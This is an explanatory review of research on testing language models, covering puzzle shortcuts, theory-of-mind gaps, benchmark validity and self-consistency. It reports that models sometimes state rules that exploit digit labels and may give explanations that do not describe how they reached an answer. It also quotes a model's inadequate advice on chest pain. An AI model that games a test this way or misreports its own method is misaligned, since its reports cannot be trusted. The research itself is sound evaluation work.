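| Unintended | Fits the examples in some other way | Sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two (Gemini) |
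| Incorrect | Doesn't fit all the examples | Remove all the smallest objects (o3) |

Gemini's rule relies on the order of the digits, which were only supposed to be labels. Classifying the rules takes some judgment, but when four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of researchers agreed on about 85% of them on average.

### Right grids with unintended rules

When the models received text and could run Python code, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The figure for people is 9% without the correct grids whose rules the researchers could not classify.

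People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no digits to exploit, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with text. The image results are some evidence that this difference in format doesn't fully explain o3's shortcuts. When o3 worked from pictures, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. However, o3 could use Python to turn the pictures into numbers, and misreading a picture can also produce a rule that looks like a shortcut.

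An unintended rule isn't a mistake about the examples, since it fits all of them. It matters because it may fail on the next grid. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report make it possible to calculate how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid:

| Model | Intended rule, text | Unintended rule, text | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% | 19% |
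| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% | 28% |

With text, the models were much more likely to get the grid right if they had stated the intended rule. This is probably partly because both the rule and the grid are easier to get right on easy puzzles. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the rule a model states helps predict whether it will get the grid right.

Beger and colleagues also tested directly whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depends on the digits. They took puzzles from ARC, the better-known benchmark behind ConceptARC, and replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". Accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The transformations had not changed, so the original scores overstate how well the model finds them when the labels are unfamiliar. Some of the drop may come from the odd appearance of the symbols rather than the loss of shortcuts that relied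 on the digits. Reassigning the same ten digits to different colours would separate these two causes, because it would keep the format familiar but remove any pattern in the order of the digits.

### Right rules with wrong grids

With images, the models did worse on their grids than on their stated rules. The second column shows the number of puzzles for which a model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right.

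| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

We can't compare this with people, because the original study collected their rules only when their grids were correct.

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in reading the pictures. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as getting the size of the grid wrong, in 49% of o3's attempts and 77% of Gemini's. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on three similar sets of puzzles in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025). They had a model describe each picture separately, then solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. A description of one picture can't give away a rule that only shows up across several pictures, so any improvement should come from better perception. The models did substantially better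 with the descriptions.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. That share may be too high, because they blamed each failure on the earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and would have got the rule wrong anyway, they counted only the misreading.

Writing out the answer can be hard too, even with text. o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, which often have small answer grids, while people scored 61%. On clean-up puzzles, which require removing stray cells and copying everything else, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to produce complex grids. But the clean-up puzzles also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules, so the models often had trouble finding the right rule.

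*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar failure, the knowing-doing gap, in which a model writes a correct algorithm but doesn't follow it when asked to solve the problem. Running the algorithm as a computer program can get around this. If the program gives the right answer, the explanation contained everything needed to solve the problem, and the model failed only in carrying out the steps.

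### Ten test grids for each rule

A model can get a single grid right by luck or wrong by a slip. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,600 new puzzles covering the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

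Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. Their results also show that the model mastered some puzzles. If every grid had an independent 63% chance of being right, the model would get all ten right for only about 1% of the puzzles. Getting all ten right is also a strict test, because a model that always found the rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would pass only 60% of the time. The study scored only grids, so we can't tell how often a model had the right rule but misapplied it.

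Three examples may also be too few to rule out partial rules. The researchers trained a small network from scratch, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, it solved all ten for 58%. Language models don't learn each puzzle from scratch, so this is weaker evidence about them.

The researchers then looked at Qwen3.5-27B's hidden states after it had read the examples. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together than two with different labels, where chance is 50%. At the layer with the clearest grouping, it was 73% for the operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 65% for the concept, such as inside and outside. The model therefore seems to group puzzles more by the operation than by the concept that determines where to apply it. Mondorf and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, and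 suggest shifting a puzzle's hidden state towards another group to check whether the model then performs that group's operation.

### Recognising a belief and predicting what follows from it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people and to reason about them. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote tests that separate recognising a belief from using it. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model answers three questions:

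1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Across 1,147 stories, GPT-5 got 98.5% of the awareness questions right, but only 64.4% of the questions about behaviour and 40.0% of the judgments. Guessing would give 50% on each. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran the same test on three smaller models:

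| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |

Llama's 28.9% is well below chance, so it wasn't just guessing. It usually predicted what the characters would do if they knew what the reader knows.

The awareness scores are less impressive than they look, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that answered "No" to everything would score 100%. Gu and colleagues chose such stories because a prediction about behaviour can show whether a model is following the character's beliefs only when those beliefs differ from the facts. This justifies using them for the behaviour question, but the awareness question also needs stories in which the character does know.

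The judgment question is ambiguous because buying mouldy crisps is reasonable given what Mary knows, but a bad idea given the facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called one such choice unreasonable whether or not the person was aware of the problem. It may have been judging the choice by the facts rather than failing to understand what the person believed. But when Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, none raised the score above 30%.

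The scores also depend on how researchers get the model's answers. Gu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write its answers, and it scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the three questions. When Saxena and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the answer options, the judgment score was half as high, though the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

People did well on all three questions in a sample of 50 stories. This comparison favours people, though, because Gu and colleagues had kept only the stories that three human annotators all considered valid.

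### Missing capacity or unused competence?

Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to the behaviour that follows from it. Or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it consistently under ordinary conditions. To investigate, the researchers gave the models several kinds of help. These are the results for Llama:

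| Help | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder of the mental state | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| One answered example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Weight update | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and weight update | 69.7% | 33.7% |

For the reminder, the researchers added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt. The answered example was a behaviour question from a similar story, with its correct answer. For the weight update, they trained a small set of added parameters on an answered example for three steps, then reset them before the next question.

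The reminder shows the model that awareness matters, which the model may have failed to notice. This weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence of unused competence, since the reminder repeats only what the model has already answered. And because "No" is always right, a model with a fixed bias towards "No" would write itself a correct reminder without recognising anything. The improvement is also smaller than it seems, because 63.2% is only 0.26 when corrected for chance.

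The answered example gave Llama new information. It raised Llama's score for behaviour but lowered its score for judgment. If Llama had started to reason from what Mary believes, both scores should have risen. Llama may instead have learned which kind of answer tends to be right for behaviour questions.

Updating a model's weights can teach it something it didn't know before. When Saxena and colleagues trained Llama only on the text of the stories, its overall score rose from 51.5% to 51.7%. Training on the answers raised it to 54.2%, so the benefit came mainly from the answers.

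Saxena and colleagues conclude that recovery shows the ordinary test understates what a model can achieve, but not that the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start. That seems right, because a student who solves a problem after seeing a worked example may have remembered the method or just learned it.

A lack of recovery also doesn't prove that a capacity is missing. In DynToM, another benchmark, characters' mental states change over five scenes. Even with a correct table of these states in the prompt, Llama scored only 22.0% overall, compared with 19.7% without help. This suggests that it had trouble using the mental states as well as identifying them, but a different prompt might have worked better.

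The evidence that models have abilities they don't use is stronger for larger models. When Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reminder and told it to think carefully about what each person was aware of, its judgment score rose from 15.3% to 94.7%. They didn't tell it that Mary's ignorance made her choice reasonable, so GPT-4o must have been able to infer that itself. It lacked the habit of considering awareness without a prompt, and whether that habit is part of theory of mind is open to dispute.

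### Three explanations for a mismatch

When a model's explanation and its answers disagree, there are at least three possibilities:

- **The concept is absent.** The model has learned to produce a good explanation but can't do anything with it.
- **The concept is present but not applied.** Something gets in the way, such as a misread picture or a failure to notice that the concept is relevant.
- **The explanation doesn't report what the model did.** The model reached its answer by another method and then described a plausible one.

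Beger and colleagues address the last possibility by checking whether each grid matched the rule that came with it, and over 90% did. But they seem to have made allowances for visual errors, since o3's image grids matched its rules 97% of the time even though its grid was wrong half the times it stated the intended rule. A match also doesn't show that the model used the rule, because two different rules can produce the same grid.

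A better test would use new grids on which the intended rule and the model's stated rule give different answers. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a strip of coloured cells, with each colour written as a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude stated a different rule that also fits the examples, which was to take the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-lowest digit. Suppose a tester gives it the strip 3, 8, 5, 1, 6. The middle colour is 5, but every colour appears once, so Claude's rule gives 3. If Claude answers 3 and keeps following its stated rule on similar strips, it is probably using that rule. If it keeps choosing the middle colour, its explanation misdescribes its method, and it understands the puzzle better than the explanation suggests.

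The test also works for a model that states the intended rule but gives wrong answers:

| Explanation | Answers on new strips | Effect of removing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | No consistent link to the middle colour | Little improvement |
| Present but not applied | Mostly the middle colour, with scattered slips | Clear improvement |
| Rule not used | A consistent match with some other rule | Answers still follow the other rule |

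The tester could remove an obstacle by replacing a picture with text or using a shorter strip. A model that follows another rule might still have the concept of a middle, so the tester should also check whether it can choose the middle colour when told to. The tester would need many strips and repeated runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time.

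For theory of mind, the tester could add stories in which Mary can see the mould through clear packaging. A model that understands the situation should say that she is aware of the mould and predict that she will report it. The tester could also give the model a false reminder about what Mary believes. If the model's prediction changes to fit, it can predict behaviour from a stated belief, whether or not it can identify the belief on its own.

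Merely mentioning the right answer is weak evidence that a model knew it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, models named the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision. The study treats this as a failure to act on knowledge. But the models sometimes listed several treatments without choosing one, and a doctor who did that might not know which was best.

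Internal readouts can help, but they have a similar weakness. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The two numbers aren't comparable, because a model can rank cases well and still miss hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high.

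To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its answers change. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) illustrates why. A readout direction separated real names from invented ones perfectly, but pushing the hidden states along it barely changed the model's behaviour. A different direction, linked to refusing to answer, did change the behaviour, although it was poor at detecting invented names.

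## How can a test separate knowledge from the method used to measure it?

A test score depends on both what the tester wants to measure and how the test measures it. A tester who measures one thing in one way can't separate the two. Measuring at least two things in at least two ways shows whether scores vary with the subject of the questions or with their format. Psychologists developed this approach in the 1950s, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models.

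This approach checks construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the tester set out to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 18.5% used only multiple choice, 17.8% only free responses, 13.2% only answers of a few words, and 8.6% only structured formats that a program can read. The scores from these benchmarks, about 58% of the total, can't be used to measure how much the response format matters, because each benchmark used only one. Only 35% of the benchmarks reviewed included a comparison with another benchmark of something similar.

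### Two concepts in two formats

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. The trait is what the tester wants to measure, such as a language model's grasp of a concept. The method is everything about the test that could also be used to measure something else, such as a list of four options. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method.

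Psychologists suspected method variance long before they could demonstrate it. In one early case, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had a correlation of 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. E. L. Thorndike thought this was unreasonably high and took it as a sign that raters let a general impression of each teacher affect both ratings. But intelligent teachers might really have better voices, so a second way of measuring each trait is needed to settle the question.

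A tester who measures two traits with two methods can check for convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits agree less. A test can fail either check. The parts of one social intelligence test correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a mental alertness test that used other methods, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

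Here is an invented example for language models. Suppose testers ask many models whether various energy sources are renewable and whether they are emission-free, meaning that using them gives off no carbon dioxide. They ask about each concept once with lettered options and once with written answers, then calculate how the four scores correlate across the models:

| | Renewable, letters | Emission-free, letters | Renewable, written |
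|---|---|---|---|
| Emission-free, letters | 0.70 | | |
| Renewable, written | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Emission-free, written | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This is a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske check it for four things:

1. Scores for the same concept in different formats should agree substantially. Here the correlation is 0.30, which is modest.
2. They should agree more than scores for different concepts in different formats. They do, by 0.30 to 0.20.
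3. They should agree more than scores for different concepts in the same format. They don't, because 0.30 is far below 0.70.
4. The concepts should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the format. Checking this takes at least three concepts.

These scores depend more on the answer format than on the topic. A model's multiple-choice score on renewable energy predicts its multiple-choice score on emissions much better than it predicts its written score on renewable energy.

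A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose each score is the sum of independent parts: one common to all four scores, one for the concept, one for the format, and a remainder that no other score shares. If *g*, *c* and *m* are the shares of the variance (the spread of scores across models) that come from the common part, the concept and the format, then:

$$g = 0.20 \qquad g + c = 0.30 \qquad g + m = 0.70$$

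The concept accounts for 10% of the variance and the format for 50%. The common part accounts for 20%, and the remaining 20% is noise or specific to one combination of concept and format.

Campbell and Fiske give a real example with people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, which they took from earlier data. One set of questions used words and the other used pictures:

| Comparison | Correlations |
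|---|---|
| Same subject, different form | 0.61 and 0.51 |
| Different subject, same form | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| Different subject, different form | 0.49 and 0.45 |

Vernon, another psychologist, estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor, just over 21% from the form of the questions and just over 11% from the subject. The general factor could be real competence, perhaps from working in industry. It could also include motivation to do well on tests, or skill at multiple choice, since both sets of questions used that format. The 21% and 11% are therefore minimum estimates of the effects of method and knowledge, respectively.

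### Agreement between similar methods

Two methods can give the same result because they are nearly the same method. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods "reliability" and use "validity" for agreement between very different ones.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how far a measurement can be from what it is meant to measure, although it concerns traits and not knowledge. Contreras asked 25 models about their own tendencies, such as caution and wordiness, and put each question to each model 30 times. One scoring method averaged the 30 replies. For the seven models that make their token probabilities available, Contreras also calculated the average that those probabilities imply. Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.999, which was almost inevitable because the average of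 enough samples will be close to the average implied by the probabilities.

Across 25 models, two types of question gave unrelated scores for the same tendencies, with a mean correlation of −0.067. One type had the models rate statements about themselves, and the other had them choose what they would do in a short scenario. Noise may explain part of this, since each tendency had 20 statements but only five scenarios. But the self-ratings also had a mean correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The self-ratings were highly reliable, since they were stable from one run to the next, but they were not a valid measure of the tendencies.

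Noise can make any correlation look too low, including the 0.30 in the invented matrix. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If all four scores had a reliability of 0.80, the 0.30 would become 0.38 and the 0.70 would become 0.88, so the format would still have the larger effect on the scores.

The correction fails when reliabilities are low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn. It gave an impossible correlation, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of 100 image categories.

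*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful solution. It estimates each combination of trait and method from several questions, using a statistical model that separates error from real differences, and then formally tests Campbell and Fiske's conditions. The paper demonstrates this approach on data from 18,047 students. Studies of language models rarely have nearly that many test-takers. With 25 models, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.40.

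### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used 53 models to look for convergence and discrimination in 56 existing benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks cover capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 cover safety topics such as bias and refusing harmful requests. The researchers labelled each benchmark with a concept, based on what its makers said it measured. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings.

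Before doing so, they dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too closely to rank. They dropped four others because answer-format problems made the rankings differ from those in an earlier study. Leaving out this second group may make format look less important than it is.

Model rankings tended to agree across benchmarks with the same capability label, which is evidence of convergence. But rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with each other. To check this on individual answers, the researchers predicted whether a model would get a question right, using either a single ability score for each pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. So the results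 give little reason to treat knowledge and reasoning, as these benchmarks measure them, as different abilities.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. They could still be good tests, since a label such as "bias" can refer to several different things.

To study the effect of format, Desai and colleagues compared all the benchmarks for the concepts of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They sorted these benchmarks into multiple choice, free text that a program checks for an exact match, and free text that another language model grades. Sharing a format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they separated only the benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

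These coefficients probably don't measure the effect of format alone. The benchmarks contain different questions, so those that share a format may also be alike in other ways, such as topic or difficulty. In Campbell and Fiske's design, every method measures every trait, which makes it much easier to separate the effects of method and trait.

The results are more convincing where the researchers could compare versions of one benchmark. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more than rankings for gender bias from different benchmarks. A real link between the two biases could explain the agreement within a benchmark, but not why two tests of gender bias agree less.

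The approach can also reveal that a benchmark measures something unexpected. In one question from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

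### General ability and model size

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which might raise or lower a model's scores on everything at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to deal with this by estimating the capabilities behind the scores. The starting point is a latent factor model, which psychologists use to study human abilities:

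$$x = Lf + e$$

In the equation *x* = *Lf* + *e*, *x* is the list of a model's benchmark scores, *f* is a shorter list of capabilities that nobody can observe directly, *L* is the strength of the link between each benchmark and each capability, and *e* is error. Suppose a benchmark of word problems has a link of 0.6 with mathematics and 0.3 with reading. A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics and one below in reading should score 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 standard deviations above average on it. For convergent validity, two mathematics benchmarks should both have strong links with mathematics, and for discriminant validity, a geography benchmark should have a much weaker link with mathematics.

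Earlier attempts to apply this to language models found that one factor dominated. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into categories of human ability, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the categories didn't fit, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Kearns argues that such factors are largely a stand-in for model size. The evidence is mixed. Size explained 25% of the variance in that general factor. In a smaller study of 29 models, the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size, so size explained about half of its variance. The rest might come from better training or, as with the mechanical and electrical facts, from a shared test format.

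Larger models usually know more, so subtracting the effect of size from the scores would remove some of the knowledge a tester wants to measure. Kearns avoids this with a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. This model fit results from a large public leaderboard better than the ordinary factor model after adjusting for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method that ignores measurement error.

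Factor models assume that the test-takers represent a larger population, and Kearns doubts that language models do. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The models in use also change quickly, so a factor that appears in one year's models might not appear in the next year's.

### A proposal for one framework

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a matrix to combine nine existing measures of model behaviour. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Changes to the prompt, such as rewording or translation, serve as the methods, and the tester measures how far the answers move. If a model's answers move a lot after translation but little after rewording, the instability comes from the change of language. If they move after every kind of change, Sakhawat and colleagues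 treat instability as a trait of the model.

The proposal is conceptual and does little to solve the problem of measuring knowledge. It divides each observed movement into a part from the trait, a part from the method and random error. But the size of one movement can't determine all three, so a tester would still need to measure several traits, each with several methods.

Sakhawat and colleagues also exclude logic, arithmetic and computer code, because changing a single symbol can reverse the meaning. Factual claims often have the same problem. "Tidal power is renewable" and "Tidal power is not renewable" differ by one word, but only the first is true.

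### Why agreement across models is not enough

The matrix and the factor model both compare language models with each other. They can show that a test ranks those models well, but not that any one model uses a single concept for its answers in different channels.

Suppose three models answer 100 questions by choosing a letter, then answer the same questions in writing. They score 40, 60 and 80 in each format, so the correlation between their scores in the two formats is 1. But the second model may have got different questions right each time. Its two sets of 60 correct answers could have as few as 20 questions in common, in which case it would get the other 80 right in only one format.

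If all three models scored 80 in both formats, we couldn't calculate a correlation because the scores would not vary. This would be true even if each model got exactly the same 80 questions right both times.

Discriminant validity has a similar problem, because different traits can be correlated. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Knowledge and reasoning could likewise be separate within each model and still both increase from small models to large ones.

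### Crossing the same cases with several channels

To study one model, a tester can build a matrix with cases in place of models. The tester uses each case, such as tidal power, in questions about both concepts in every channel. The correlations then show whether the model tends to succeed on the same cases in different channels.

The choice of cases matters. These four energy sources cover every combination of the two concepts:

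| | Emission-free in use | Gives off carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable | Tidal power | Firewood |
| Not renewable | Nuclear power | Coal |

If the tester used only sources like tidal power and coal, a model that answered Yes to everything would be right about both properties of tidal power and wrong about both properties of coal. Its scores for the two concepts would correlate perfectly, although it knew nothing about either. With equal numbers of sources that have both properties, neither, only the first, and only the second, the correlation would be zero.

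The test also needs many cases. With 100 cases, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.20, and halving that margin takes 400 cases. The model will be more familiar with some energy sources than others, and it can do better on the familiar ones for both concepts in every channel. Familiarity then acts as a general factor, much as size does across models, so the tester should again compare agreement within a concept with agreement between concepts.

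Each channel should be tested with several wordings and, where there are answer options, several orders. Li and Ni suggest that the tester can average scores across versions if they are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name them, as with small changes in wording. If the result names the version, or the tester is unsure, each version should have its own score. Under this rule, answer channels clearly need separate scores.

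In Li and Ni's tests on a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Llama's drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation, so it probably reflects the prompt's format more than Llama's knowledge of science. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and comparing averages gave a single winner in 15 of them.

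Adding wordings can improve a test more than adding questions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines how reliably a probe reading distinguishes one model from another when the template, the text around the question, changes. With one template, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited templates would raise it to 0.541. The figures for answer channels may be quite different, but a tester can estimate them in a small trial before deciding how many questions, templates and channels to use.

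### Counting the disagreements

Correcting each channel's score for chance isn't enough, because two models can have the same corrected scores for different reasons. Suppose two models each give a yes/no verdict and a written explanation for 100 cases. The grader accepts only explanations that give the right reason, so guessing an explanation almost never works. Each model gets 70 verdicts and 40 explanations right. After correction for chance, each scores 0.40 in both channels.

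| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 28 |
| Only the verdict right | 30 | 42 |
| Only the explanation right | 0 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 18 |

Model A gives the right verdict on all 40 cases it can explain and on half of the other 60. We would expect these results if it understood those 40 cases and guessed on the rest.

Model B gets 70% of verdicts right whether or not it can explain the case (28 out of 40 and 42 out of 60). Its success at explaining a case therefore doesn't help predict whether its verdict is right, and we have no evidence that the same knowledge produces both. The two models would look identical in a report that gave only the scores or their average.

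The raw correlation between the channels is 0 for Model B and 0.53 for Model A, where lucky guesses weaken it. To judge whether 0.53 is low, the tester needs to know what correlation a model with a single body of knowledge would produce. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses this kind of check for models' preferences, comparing the real results with artificial data in which five ways of measuring a preference all reflect the same underlying preferences, so that any disagreement between them comes from noise. A tester of knowledge could simulate a model that understands 40% of cases and guesses on the rest, then see whether the real model's channels disagree more than the simulated ones.

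A benchmark for audio models shows what such a table can look like in practice. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asks models the same questions as multiple choice and as open questions. In 39% of cases, the open answer was partly right. The others divide as follows:

| | Open answer right | Open answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

When the open answer was wrong, the models still chose the right option in 19 of 34 cases (56%). Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models often seem to have known enough to recognise an answer they couldn't produce. The 6% shows that options can also mislead. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them then chose a more dramatic option.

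### What a failure to converge can mean

Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two methods disagree. It may be that neither method measures the trait, or that one of them measures something else. Or the trait may not be a single thing, so that each method draws on a different ability.

When two kinds of output disagree, a third can help decide between them, as long as it isn't another way of scoring the same probabilities. If written explanations agree with verdicts on new cases, but lettered answers agree with neither, the lettered test is probably the problem. The tester can then look for what that test measures instead, perhaps by checking whether the model's lettered answers about renewable energy depend on emissions. If they do, the model will call nuclear power renewable and firewood non-renewable.

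The last explanation becomes more plausible if every channel gives stable results under new wordings and distinguishes the two concepts, but the channels still disagree about particular cases. The model may then have learned partly separate abilities for different kinds of answer, as Elhelo and colleagues suggest for facts. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued that, strictly speaking, every measuring procedure defines its own concept, which would make "renewable by letter" and "renewable in writing" two concepts. Campbell and Fiske's less strict standard requires only some agreement between clearly different methods, so a few stable disagreements wouldn't show that a model has two concepts. Results like Model B's, with no agreement beyond chance, would be much harder to reconcile with a single concept.

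## If several channels agree, does the model know?

Agreement between channels shows that a model gives a stable answer, but not that the answer is true. A model with a firm misconception will repeat it however a tester asks. Right answers in several channels are better evidence of knowledge than a right answer in one, but how much better depends on whether the channels could all go wrong for the same reason.

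### Consistent models and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Zoë Hitzig and Marina Mancoridis (first author of the potemkin study) test whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it judges what it wrote. They tell the model to produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a concept, then ask it in a separate call whether the result has that property. The model scores 1 if its judgment fits the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Its self-consistency is its average score, corrected for chance.

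The twelve tests fall into three families:

| Family | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edited multiple-choice questions | 2 | Change "What is 3 + 5?" so that none of the listed answers is right, then solve the new question |
| Explanations | 4 | Give a right answer with a wrong explanation, then judge whether that is what it is |
| Examples and properties | 6 | Write an invalid example of a concept, then judge whether it is invalid |

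Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 such pairs on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts from five benchmarks. Average scores ranged from −0.08, when models had to recognise their own incomplete reasoning, to 0.91, when they had to notice that an example lacked one of its listed attributes.

The scores require no answer key, so they can't show whether a consistent model is right. To find out, the researchers used 215 medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The mistakes came from the pipeline described in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), in which language models played doctor and patient, and two AI judges looked for the doctor's mistakes. The pipeline then turned each mistake into a short scenario for testing other models. In one scenario, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is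 anxiety. A model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and mentioned emergency care only in case they got worse. The physicians thought it should have given urgent safety instructions first.

The more self-consistent models tended to reproduce more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. By their estimate, raising self-consistency by 0.2 would multiply the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.25, enough to raise a 50% rate to about 56%. They call this the consistency dilemma. Developers often have a model check its own work, and a consistent model seems the natural choice for such checks.

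### How strong is the evidence?

The analysis covers 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, but the link between self-consistency and mistakes appears only when comparing one model with another. There were nine models to compare, because Gemini 3 Pro became unavailable during the project. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The nine models differ in many ways besides consistency, and any of those differences could explain the pattern.

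The result also depends on which tests are included. It is statistically significant with all twelve (p = 0.036), but not without the test of incomplete reasoning (p = 0.236). Leaving out any one of three other tests raises p slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of mistakes may matter too, because the pipeline tried its scenarios on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it favoured scenarios that these two models failed, that alone would make them look more vulnerable than the rest.

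Some of the apparent consistency may come from a tendency to say Yes. Yes is the consistent answer in all ten tests that end in a yes/no judgment, even when the question is whether an example is invalid, so a model that always said Yes would get a perfect score on them. The models did not always say Yes, and did so less than half the time when asked about incomplete reasoning. But a weaker tendency would still raise their scores, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated it from actual consistency.

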